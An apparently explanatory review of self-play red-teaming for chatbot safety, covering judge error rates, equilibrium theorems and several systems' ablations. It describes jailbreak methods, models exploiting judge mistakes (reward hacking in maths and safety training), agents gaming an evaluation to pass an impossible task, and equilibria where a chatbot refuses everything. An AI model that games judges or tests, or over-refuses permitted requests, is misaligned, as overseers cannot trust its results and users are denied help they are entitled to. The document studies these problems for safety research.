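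Judges may still do better than a coin across all replies, because the people checked only those that the first judge had flagged. That judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. But an attacker in training earns its rewards from flagged replies, so accuracy on those replies matters a great deal.

Changing the judge can also change the result. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, two recent judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the chatbots tested.

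### How an accurate judge can give a misleading rate

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attacks and 100 succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures as successes.

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack truly succeeded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Attack truly failed | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

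The judge reports an attack success rate of 2.88% when the true share of successful attacks is 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here that is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288. The judge is right about 97.9% of the attacks, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them. The judge's kappa is only 0.46.

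If the attacker earns a point for each reported success, 198 of its 288 points (69%) come from attacks that failed. Reinforcement learning then makes all 288 attacks more likely, including the 198 that failed. With a zero-sum score like Self-RedTeam's, the defender loses points for its harmless replies to those 198 attacks and gains points for the 10 harmful replies that the judge missed.

The problem gets worse as the defender improves. If 20% of attacks truly succeed, the same judge reports 1,800 real successes and 160 false ones, so 92% of the attacker's points come from real successes. If only 0.1% succeed, it reports 9 real successes and about 200 false ones, and the share falls to 4%. A judge that works well early in self-play can therefore become useless later without changing. The measured success rate also cannot fall below 2%, however safe the chatbot becomes.

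In principle, one can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This works only if the error rates are known very precisely. If the researchers believed the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of failed attacks instead of 2%, they would estimate a true success rate of 0.4%. If they believed it wrongly flagged 1.5%, they would estimate 1.6%.

The judge's error rates also vary from one chatbot to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two chatbots, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss successful attacks on the first chatbot and to count failed attacks on the second as successes.

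### Training against the judge's mistakes

If the 198 false alarms were scattered at random, the attacker could learn little from them. But suppose they all came from 400 attacks that made the chatbot produce a particular kind of gibberish. Those attacks would earn a point about half the time, compared with about 1% for the others, so the attacker would soon produce mostly attacks of that kind.

Paulus and colleagues argue similarly against giving the attacker the opposite of the defender's score. Under that scoring, the attacker wins by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

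An attack can also benefit from false alarms without learning anything. Best-of-N, one method in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. With that many attempts, the judge is likely to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any method, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

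Mathematics gives a cleaner test of training against a judge, because researchers can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, rewarding them when a model judge accepted the answer. In one case, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less. The wrong answers that judges accepted were often fluent and almost right. One was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

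A flaw in a judge matters only if the model in training comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) built a maths judge that accepted any answer without the usual box around the result. One model began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another run, the model produced only five unboxed answers out of 76,800 and never exploited the flaw. Self-play attackers search for unusual replies, so they may be more likely to find such flaws.

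Defenders can exploit a judge too, by giving harmful replies that it passes as safe. Lee and colleagues looked for this while training Llama-3.1-8B, using a second judge, Qwen3Guard, to measure what the first judge, Jev, missed. When the reward was Jev's estimated probability that a reply was safe, the share of replies to harmful requests that were harmful but confidently passed by Jev fell from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main run. When they rounded the same probability to 0 or 1, that share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Yet in both of those runs, the share of a standard set of 300 harmful requests that drew harmful help still fell from 29% to about 16%, so someone looking only at that benchmark would have thought the training had worked.

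### Checking the attacks and the judge

The easiest remedy is to throw out invalid attacks before scoring them. Wallace and colleagues used programs and model judges to check that GPT-Red had changed only material a real attacker could reach, such as one search result, and gave it zero reward if it had broken the rules. For jailbreaks, they also rejected messages that already contained the harmful text and only asked for something like a translation, because the reply would tell the user nothing new. A third check rejected conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Similarly, in AdvGame, an attack that abandons the purpose of its seed can never win a comparison.

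Developers can also choose a judge that rarely raises false alarms. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) chose Llama Guard for this reason, although GPT-4 agreed with human experts more often. In the worked example, cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would leave about 20 false alarms. Even if the new judge caught only 45 of the 100 real successes, more than two-thirds of the attacker's points would be for real successes. But the defender would go unpunished for 55 harmful replies instead of 10, so even the best judge for training an attacker may be bad for training a defender.

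Human spot checks find false alarms easily. If people read 100 of the 288 flagged replies, they should find about 69 harmless ones. Missed successes are much harder to find, because there are only 10 among the 9,712 replies that the judge passed, and a random sample of 100 would probably contain none. Lee and colleagues therefore had people concentrate on replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13% of these, so Qwen3Guard's flags greatly overstated how much harm Jev was missing. Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of human-written injections against GPT-5.6 and found, by reading the only recorded success, that it was a grading mistake.

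A test that nobody can pass honestly is another useful check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes AI agents that scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, including one that was accidentally impossible. The agents had been gaming the evaluation, and the same system scored 68% in a clean environment without tools.

Finally, developers can keep a second judge out of training and use it only for measurement. Tan and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 when they tested their attackers. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used GPT-4o and human raters in the same way, and still lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem. Lee and colleagues recommend two outside judges. When they used WildGuard, which is also Self-RedTeam's judge, as the reward, Qwen3Guard detected no change in the rate of harmful replies that WildGuard passed,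 but a second outside judge detected a rise in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01% of replies to harmful requests. Most of the replies behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the requested help.

A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed; if their errors were unrelated, it would be expected to miss about 3. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Much stronger models may not solve this. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ten replies that Jev had confidently passed but whose final human label was "harmful", and each model caught at most one. But none of the ten had been labelled harmful by both human annotators, so it is debatable whether the models were wrong.

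## Does the theory guarantee a safe chatbot?

The theory does not guarantee the safety of any chatbot that exists today. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every message safely, but nobody has shown that training reaches such an equilibrium. A chatbot could also satisfy the theorem and still be useless.

### The game and the theorem

The attacker sends a message x and the defender returns a reply y. The attacker's strategy, A, assigns a probability to each message it could write. The defender's strategy, D, assigns probabilities to the possible replies to each message. The judge then gives the pair a reward r(x, y) between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply always gets −1, and a safe one gets at least 0. The defender tries to make the average reward as high as possible and the attacker tries to make it as low as possible:

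min over A, max over D, of V(A, D), where V(A, D) is the average of r(x, y).

This is simpler than the scoring Liu and colleagues used in training, which has separate terms for refusals, format and faithfulness to the seed.

The theorem is that if the strategies A* and D* form a Nash equilibrium, then r(x, D*(x)) ≥ 0 for every message x. To see why, suppose some message x₀ drew an unsafe reply. The attacker could send x₀ every time and hold the average reward down to −1. If the average was above −1, the attacker gains by switching to x₀. If the average was already −1, the defender gains by refusing everything, which earns at least 0. Either way, the strategies were not in equilibrium, so no such x₀ can exist at equilibrium.

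The result is attractive because it covers messages that the attacker never sends, whereas a test on a list of attacks covers only that list. In her talk, Jaques describes the game as "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model", which is more cautious than the talk's title.

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same message. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, and in that case the argument only shows that the average reward for each message is at least 0. Suppose a safe answer to a harmless chemistry question earns +1 and a dangerous one earns −1. If the defender answers safely 60% of the time and dangerously 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. An attacker that keeps the defender's average reward at 0 with other messages gains nothing by sending this one, so this can be an equilibrium even though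 40% of replies to the question are unsafe.

### What has to be true for the theorem to apply

The theorem needs training to reach equilibrium, the attacker to be able to produce every relevant message, and the judge to be right.

Two players who keep improving against each other don't necessarily settle down. In a very simple game, the attacker picks a number a, the defender picks a number d, and the defender's reward is a × d. The equilibrium is a = d = 0. If both players take small steps of size η in the direction that helps them, then a becomes a − ηd and d becomes d + ηa, and

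(new a)² + (new d)² = (1 + η²)(a² + d²).

So the players circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. With η = 0.1, they are about 4.4 times as far away after 300 steps, the length of a Self-RedTeam run. The example shows that training can miss an equilibrium that exists. It doesn't predict what Self-RedTeam will do, because training a language model involves penalties and limits on step size that can damp this circling. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues describe a decade of work on alternative algorithms for games with hidden information, which researchers developed because they thought plain self-play failed there. Rudolph and colleagues call that failure "putative", so whether plain self-play fails in these games is still an open question.

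A developer can check for equilibrium by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker does better than the old one, the old pair was not at equilibrium. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes this check on simulated robots that had trained by self-play to be robust. The robots won less often against the new opponents, so they could not have been at a global Nash equilibrium with their training partners. The new opponents won by confusing the robots, without learning to play well in general.

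If the new attacker fails, the developer learns much less, because a better attacker might succeed. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) reports the same kind of attack on self-play agents in two simpler games. In one game, some agents were vulnerable but others were hard to attack, and in the other, the attack worked only when the players had a communication channel.

Self-RedTeam's defenders don't pass this kind of check. After self-play, the three Qwen models still gave harmful replies to 10.8% to 18.5% of harmful requests when tested with PAIR, an automated attacker that rewrites its message after seeing each reply. Each PAIR attack is a single message, so it falls within the theorem's game. No such attack would succeed at the theorem's equilibrium, so the models had not reached it, unless the judge in that test was wrong about every success.

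The assumption about the attacker's reach is harder to check. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes single messages based on seeds, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks spread over several turns or hidden in a web page. Even among single messages, the attacker may not find every attack it could write. Jaques first says that the defender will be safe against any prompt the adversary "can pose", and later against whatever prompt it "can find". The theorem requires an attacker that would switch to x₀ if that paid off. If a real attacker never comes across x₀, both it and the defender will stop improving, and the training scores will look just like those at an equilibrium. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this more likely, since it discourages the attacker from concentrating on messages that the starting model would hardly ever write. Developers can test the defender on attacks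 from other sources, but again such tests can only find gaps, not show that there are none.

The judge is the easiest to check, because people can label a sample of replies and count its mistakes. But in the theorem, "safe" means that the judge would rate the defender's reply to every possible message as safe. A judge that is wrong about one reply in 10,000 would do well in any practical audit, and a defender could still be at equilibrium while giving unsafe replies that the judge wrongly rates as safe.

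### Can a chatbot that refuses everything be at equilibrium?

The theorem covers only safety, which La Malfa and colleagues argue makes it a poor guide to what training will produce. In their version of the game, the defender earns 0 for refusing any message, harmful or not. The table shows the defender's reward under that rule, assuming a helpful answer to a harmless message earns +1. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

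| Defender's strategy | Attacker sends harmful messages | Attacker sends harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse harmful, answer harmless | 0 | +1 |
| Answer everything | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker sends only harmful messages and the defender refuses everything. The defender gets 0 and couldn't do better against harmful messages with any other strategy. The attacker can't gain by sending harmless messages, because the defender would refuse those too and still get 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, so a chatbot that never helps anybody satisfies the theorem.

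The ideal defender in the middle row is also at equilibrium with the same attacker and also gets 0. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so the useless chatbot and the excellent one earn the same reward. They differ only on harmless messages, which this attacker never sends.

But if even one message in 100 is harmless, the ideal defender averages 0.01 and the one that refuses everything still gets 0. La Malfa and colleagues therefore consider only attackers close to one that sends only messages on which a safe reply earns no reward. They prove that if an attacker moves a share δ of its probability to other messages, the defender's average reward changes by at most 2δ. Moving 1% could raise the defender's average reward by up to 0.02. Even a gain that small is a reason to start answering, so they have to assume separately that no such gain is available.

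Self-RedTeam, by contrast, penalises the defender for refusing a harmless message. With the earlier illustrative values, H = 2 and R = 1, the table becomes:

| Defender's strategy | Attacker sends harmful messages | Attacker sends harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | +3 | +1 |
| Refuse harmful, answer harmless | +3 | +3 |
| Answer everything | −3 | +3 |

Refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium. The attacker would switch to harmless messages, which would cut the defender's reward from 3 to 1, and the defender would then do better by answering them. This is true for any positive H and R, because refusing a harmless message earns H − R and answering it earns H + R. The defender has a reason to answer even if the attacker never switches, since half the seeds are harmless and the attacker earns a reward for keeping them harmless. Against an even mix of harmful and harmless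 messages, refusing everything earns an average of 2 and the ideal defender earns 3.

Self-RedTeam's scoring supports a stronger result than the published theorem if we set aside the format and faithfulness rewards and the drift penalty. The ideal defender gets H + R whatever the attacker does, and no defender can get more. So at equilibrium the average reward is H + R, and no message from the attacker can lower it. The defender must therefore refuse every harmful message and answer every harmless one. This result also covers defenders that reply randomly, because even an occasional bad reply would bring the average reward for that message below the maximum.

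All of this assumes that the defender can tell harmful messages from harmless ones. With these values, the defender does best to refuse any message with more than a 25% chance of being harmful. If half the messages are harmful and it can't tell which, it should refuse them all. That may partly explain why Llama refused so many harmless requests when it trained without hidden reasoning.

So the critique is right that the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful chatbot, but it doesn't show that Self-RedTeam's actual reward leads a capable defender to refuse everything. The critique's experiments don't show this either. After self-play, the three Qwen models that La Malfa and colleagues tested answered 89% to 97% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, four to seven fewer requests than the untrained models answered.

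### Does sharing one model weaken the contest?

La Malfa and colleagues also criticize Self-RedTeam for using the same weights for the attacker and the defender, because any change that improves the defender also changes the attacker. They argue that this reduces the pressure between the roles until the model merely becomes consistent with itself, avoiding attacks it can already resist and no longer searching for stronger ones.

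The argument uses gradients. A role's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that role's score fastest. Multiplying two roles' gradients weight by weight and adding the results gives their inner product, which shows whether they conflict. If it is positive, a small step along one role's gradient also raises the other role's score, and if it is negative, the step lowers it.

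For example, a model might have only two weights, with a defender gradient of g_D = (3, 1) and an attacker gradient of g_A = (−2, 2). Their inner product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4. With separate models, a small step of size η along its own gradient would raise the defender's score by (3² + 1²)η = 10η and the attacker's by 8η, each measured against an unchanged opponent. A shared model must instead step along the sum of the gradients, (1, 3), which raises the defender's score by only 6η and the attacker's by 4η. Sharing would leave both gains unchanged if the inner product were 0 and increase them if it were positive, as could happen if learning to disguise requests also helped the model recognize disguised ones.

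This only makes sense if each role's gradient treats the other role as fixed. La Malfa and colleagues write both scores as functions of the same weights θ, and because the game is zero-sum, J_A(θ) = −J_D(θ) whatever the weights are. The full gradients of these two functions are exact opposites. Their sum is always zero, so the model would never learn anything, and their inner product could never be positive. But the update formula in the paper isn't zero. It is the average of

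r(x, y) × [∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x)],

where π is the model's probability of writing a text. The first term adjusts only the reply and the second adjusts only the attack, so the formula does treat the other role as fixed, even though the objectives as written don't.

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), which also has one model play both attacker and defender, makes this step explicit. The training program copies the current model, collects games between the copies, and calculates the attacker's gradient against a fixed defender. Self-RedTeam's updates are similar in that they adjust each role's text according to that role's own score.

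With the gradients defined this way, the paper's estimate of how a defender step affects the attacker leaves something out. The attacker's score changes by

η × (g_A · g_D − g_D · g_D),

and the paper has only the first product. The second is the direct effect of facing a better defender, and it always lowers the attacker's score. In the example, the total change is (−4 − 10)η = −14η. Of this, −10η is the pressure that self-play is supposed to create, and only −4η is interference from sharing weights.

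The mathematics shows that sharing weights can weaken the contest. Whether it does in a real model depends on the sign and size of the inner product, which La Malfa and colleagues don't report measuring. The two roles have different instructions and write different kinds of text, so in a model with billions of weights their gradients might barely overlap.

When the defender resists an attack, the update makes that attack less likely. The paper presents this as the model learning to avoid attacks it can handle, but an attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail. When an attack succeeds, one part of the update makes the attack more likely and the other makes the harmful reply less likely. These changes conflict only to the extent that they need the same weights to move in different directions.

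*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a similar design, with one model in both roles and opposite rewards, but draws the opposite conclusion. A judge rates each reply from 1 for a safe refusal or redirection to 5 for full compliance with the harmful request, and the attacker's reward is (score − 1) / 4. The paper claims that the competing pressures on the shared weights force the model into a "sophisticated equilibrium" of creative attack and robust defence. Neither this equilibrium nor stagnation follows from the mathematics.

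### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). It freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modify the model's calculations. They use LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. For example, a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix has 25 million entries, but an adapter of rank 32 needs only a 5,000-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-5,000 one, or 320,000 entries. The adapters in the paper add between 0.9% and 3.3% to the model's size.

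A defender step now changes only the defender's adapter, so it can't alter how the attacker writes. The attacker still gets different replies after the change, which creates the pressure the game depends on. The seeds, instructions and judge are the same as in Self-RedTeam.

The table gives some results for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Each cell shows the results for the untrained model, Self-RedTeam and ABS, in that order. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that ask the chatbot to take on an unrestricted persona.

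| Test | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildGuardTest (disguised) | 28.2 / 23.4 / 12.2% | 27.9 / 17.8 / 16.9% | 14.6 / 11.6 / 13.1% |
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak (disguised) | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1% | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6% | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6% |
| Harmful replies, DAN | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0% | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3% | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6% |
| Harmful replies, HarmBench attacks | 24.1 / 15.6 / 8.8% | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6% | 11.9 / 5.6 / 9.3% |
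| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 96.0 / 93.2 / 95.2% | 91.2 / 88.8 / 88.4% | 98.4 / 96.8 / 96.8% |

On the 3B model, ABS did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven of the paper's tests of harmful requests. On the 7B model, it did better on three, tied on one and did worse on three. On the 14B model, it did better on two and worse on five. The 14B model trained with ABS also gave harmful replies to 2.2% of WildGuardTest's undisguised requests, compared with 1.7% for the untrained model.

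This pattern could arise because small models have less room to keep the two roles apart, or because retraining all the weights does more damage to a small model. Self-RedTeam lowered the 3B model's average on five reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, mostly because its score on commonsense questions fell from 70% to 50%. ABS kept the average at 73.8%. Neither method lowered the 14B model's average.

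The 3B result also depends on the settings. La Malfa and colleagues tested four versions of the 3B adapters, and the table shows the best one. The version with the same rank as the best one but half the training gave harmful replies to 91.3% of the WildJailbreak requests, worse than Self-RedTeam's 88.5%. On the 7B model, one of the four versions collapsed during training. The judge rated all its WildJailbreak replies harmful, but it answered only 3% of the harmless XSTest requests. A chatbot that had only lost its safeguards would still answer harmless requests, so the judge may well have counted nonsense as harmful help. The paper describes strings of exclamation marks as a typical result of a collapse.

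The claim that ABS makes the 7B model more willing to answer harmless requests seems to be a mistake. The text compares 91.5% for ABS with 91.2% for the untrained model, but the main results give 88.4% for ABS. 91.5% is the ABS model's score on XSTest's harmful requests.

The best evidence that sharing weights weakens the attacker comes from testing the attackers directly. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests, sent the results to the untrained model, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. The ABS attackers succeeded on 35% of requests against the 3B model and 24% against the 7B model, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's. These gaps are too large to be chance. However, GPT-5.4's analysis of the 3B results found that Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote notes on how to improve a message without writing the message itself. This failure to do the task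 could come from retraining the whole of a small model just as easily as from conflicting gradients.

In a second test, ABS attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam defenders on 17% of requests at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against ABS defenders on 6% at both sizes. The paper concludes that Self-RedTeam's defenders are much more permissive. But the ABS attackers were stronger against the untrained models too, so the difference may come from the attackers.

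Self-RedTeam also did much worse in the critique's experiments than in those of Liu and colleagues, where it cut harmful replies on WildJailbreak by 36% to 44% for the three Qwen models. In the critique, the cuts are 7%, 19% and 22%, and the best ABS result is 24%. The two papers' figures for the untrained models also differ, so the two teams must have run the test differently, and it isn't clear which version is fairer to Self-RedTeam.

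ABS both separates the roles and replaces full retraining with small adapters. Training a single adapter to play both roles would show how much of the benefit comes from the separation, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

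## Which changes to the basic cycle improve it?

Since Self-RedTeam, researchers have changed how the judge scores, which attacks the models practise on and how the two sides take turns. The defenders in these newer systems mostly resist attacks better than Self-RedTeam's, but each system changes several things at once. The best evidence about any single change comes from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and train it again. These suggest that a better scoring method helps a lot, but their results conflict on how much it matters that the attacker keeps learning.

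### Opposed goals and noisy scores

AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues developed at Meta, avoids both opposite scores and numerical ratings of single replies. The attacker and defender have separate weights and separate goals, and the judge only compares. In each round:

1. The attacker rewrites a seed in two ways.
2. The judge discards any rewrite that no longer has the seed's purpose.
3. The defender answers each remaining message twice.
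4. For each message, the judge picks the better reply. If the seed is harmless, that is the more helpful one. If it is harmful, it is the one that better steers the user to safe, related information.
5. The judge compares the better replies to the two messages and picks the message that came closer to the attacker's goal, which is help with a harmful seed or a deflection of a harmless one.

Using the better reply in the last step means that the attacker practises against a slightly improved defender.

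The models learn from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let w and l be the probabilities that the model now gives to the winning and losing texts, and w₀ and l₀ the probabilities it gave them before training. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(w/w₀) − log(l/l₀)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.1. At the start, w = w₀ and l = l₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers it to 0.626. The judge never has to decide how good either text is.

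AdvGame also generates attacks and replies with a running average of each model's recent weights instead of the newest weights, which smooths out sudden changes. The decay rate is 0.95, which normally means averaging over roughly the last 20 steps, but under the paper's formula the newest weights would make up 95% of the average.

The table gives results for the untrained model, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, in that order, with GPT-4o as the test judge. PAIR is an automated attacker, and Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult everyday requests.

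| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak (disguised) | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5% | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4% |
| Harmful replies, DAN | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3% | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0% |
| Harmful replies, PAIR | 45.0 / 37.2 / 7.2% | 42.5 / 23.7 / 9.1% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100 / 98.4 / 94.4% | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4 / 82.8 / 81.2% | 84.4 / 75.6 / 88.0% |
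| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame greatly improved safety while slightly increasing over-refusal. On Llama, the defender refused three in ten harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, and its results on DAN barely improved. Paulus and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to Llama's weaker attacker, which covers fewer kinds of harmless messages that look suspicious. AdvGame also trains only on readable text. Against GCG, an attack that uses a model's internal gradients and produces unreadable text, its Qwen defender did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's (25.3% compared with 23.4%).

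In the ablations on Qwen, the full system gave harmful replies to 8.5% of the WildJailbreak requests. The rate rose to 16.6% with an attacker that didn't learn, 30.8% with a judge that scored replies one at a time, and 49.5% without the running average, which was worse than Self-RedTeam. Surprisingly, the attacker's learning mattered less than the other two parts, even though it is the central idea of self-play. On HarmBench it made almost no difference (4.7% with a learning attacker and 5.1% without).

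None of these ablations restores opposite scores, so the benefit of AdvGame's separate goals remains unmeasured. The closest test is a version that kept the separate models and goals but used single scores and GRPO. On Qwen, this version gave harmful replies to 22.3% of the WildJailbreak requests, about half of Self-RedTeam's rate. On Llama, the rate was only 1.5%, but the defender answered just 45.6% of the harmless requests.

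### Forgetting old attacks

A defender that always trains on the latest attacks may lose its resistance to earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes a system called Safety Self-Play, which keeps a pool of failures and returns to them. The defender's reward for a reply runs from 0 to 1. If it falls below a threshold, the attack goes into the pool. A second pool holds the harmful requests for which the attacker failed to write a good attack. Later training batches mix new exchanges with items from both pools, and the program replays the items with the highest priority:

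priority = (1 − r) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1)).

Here r is the reward from the last time the model faced the item, n is how often the program has replayed it, and c controls how much to favour rarely replayed items. This is an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, a standard way to divide effort between known weak points and untested ones.

For example, take N = 100 and c = 0.5. Attack A still gets full harmful help (r = 0) after eight replays. Attack B got a partly harmful reply (r = 0.5), and the program has never replayed it.

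- Attack A's priority is 1 + 0.5 × √(4.61/9) = 1.36.
- Attack B's priority is 0.5 + 0.5 × √4.61 = 1.57.

The program replays B first. If B gets the same partly harmful reply again, its priority falls to 1.26 and the program replays A next. With c = 0.2, the program would have replayed A first, because A's priority would have been 1.14 and B's 0.93.

The paper's text defines N as the pool size, but its algorithm defines N as the total number of replays. If N counts replays, a neglected item's priority slowly rises until the item is replayed, but if N is the pool size, the item can wait indefinitely.

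The pool may also discard attacks too soon. Each replay overwrites an attack's old reward, and the attack leaves the pool once its reward reaches the threshold. An attack that still works 40% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of leaving on its first replay. Averaging the reward over several replays would make early removal less likely.

Training cut the success rates of six attack methods on Qwen2.5-7B from between 39% and 95% to between 1% and 3%. Replay accounts for a small part of that drop. PAIR's success rate was 5.5% without replay, 4.5% with replay but without the UCB rule, and 2.4% with both. Replay helped in all 24 combinations of four models and the same six attack methods, and the UCB rule helped in 20. These tests used standard attack methods rather than attacks from early in the run, so the improvement could come mostly from extra practice on hard cases rather than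 from reduced forgetting.

In the same ablation, giving up the single shared model made the defender worse in all 24 combinations. On Qwen, for example, PAIR's success rate rose from 2.4% to 6.9%. La Malfa and colleagues predicted the opposite when they proposed Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play.

Safety Self-Play made the models less capable. Qwen's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 84.8% to 78.0% on HumanEval, a programming test. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, the lowest rate of the five defences compared. But the paper gives no figure for the untrained model, so training may have raised the refusal rate. Training used 5,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so nothing in the defender's reward discouraged over-refusal.

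### A judge that falls behind

As the attacker and defender change, they produce exchanges that a fixed judge never learned to recognise. TriPlay-RL, a system by Tan and colleagues, therefore trains the judge too. It updates the attacker, then the defender, then the judge, holding the other two fixed each time. The judge learns from the contest's attacks and replies to sort replies into harmful ones, bare refusals, and safe and useful answers. Several other safety models vote on whether each reply is harmful, and a further group of models decides whether the safe replies are useful.

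On 3,000 labelled replies, training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 48.2% to 56.2% and an 8-billion-parameter judge from 54.9% to 64.3%, so both were still wrong more than a third of the time. A 14-billion-parameter judge hardly needed the training, improving from 97.0% to 98.2%. Even that final score probably overstates its accuracy, because the test includes only replies on which two labelling methods agreed, which leaves out many ambiguous ones. The models that vote on the labels don't learn. A judge trained this way can keep up with new kinds of attack, but it will copy any mistake that most of the voters make.

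The defenders became much harder to attack. After ten rounds, the attack success rate against Qwen3-14B fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. The model's scores on four tests of reasoning, programming and following instructions changed by less than a point. Tan and colleagues don't report a test of over-refusal, though the reward favours useful answers over bare refusals. They also don't test freezing the judge alone, so the defender might have done as well with a fixed judge.

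Their ablation provides more evidence about mode collapse. It compares attackers trained with and without the rest of the cycle, and with and without a penalty for attacks that resemble their own earlier successes.

| How the attacker trained | Variety of attacks | Success against Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cycle, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
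| Full cycle, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker alone, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker alone, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker with almost no variety beat Nemotron nearly every time but almost never beat the other weak model, so a test against Nemotron alone would have made it look like the best of the four. The full cycle also preserved far more variety than the penalty did. This result fits Jaques's case for a moving defender better than Tava's experiment did.

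### Weak attackers and unstable training

Joint training can stall if the attacker starts out too weak. Under GRPO, if all of the defender's replies to a message are safe, they earn the same reward and the defender learns nothing from them. The attacker may also refuse to attack, as Llama sometimes did in Self-RedTeam.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before the attacker and defender train against each other. In this stage, the attacker learns by imitating attacks that cover 20 ways of rewriting a request, each with an explanation written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker and defender, which are separate models, then take turns learning, with a reward much like Self-RedTeam's.

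Wen and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem than Liu and colleagues did. They use a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every message, including those the attacker would never send. At such an equilibrium, every reply the defender has any chance of giving is safe. The theorem therefore covers chatbots that choose their words partly at random, which the earlier one did not. But in training the defender still sees only the messages the attacker sends, so reaching this equilibrium is no easier.

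The ablation used Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful and harmless requests in the middle columns are the disguised and suspicious-looking ones from WildJailbreak.

| Version | Harmful replies | Harmless requests answered | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker, undisguised requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Attacker that never changes | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
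| Attacker without the head start | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
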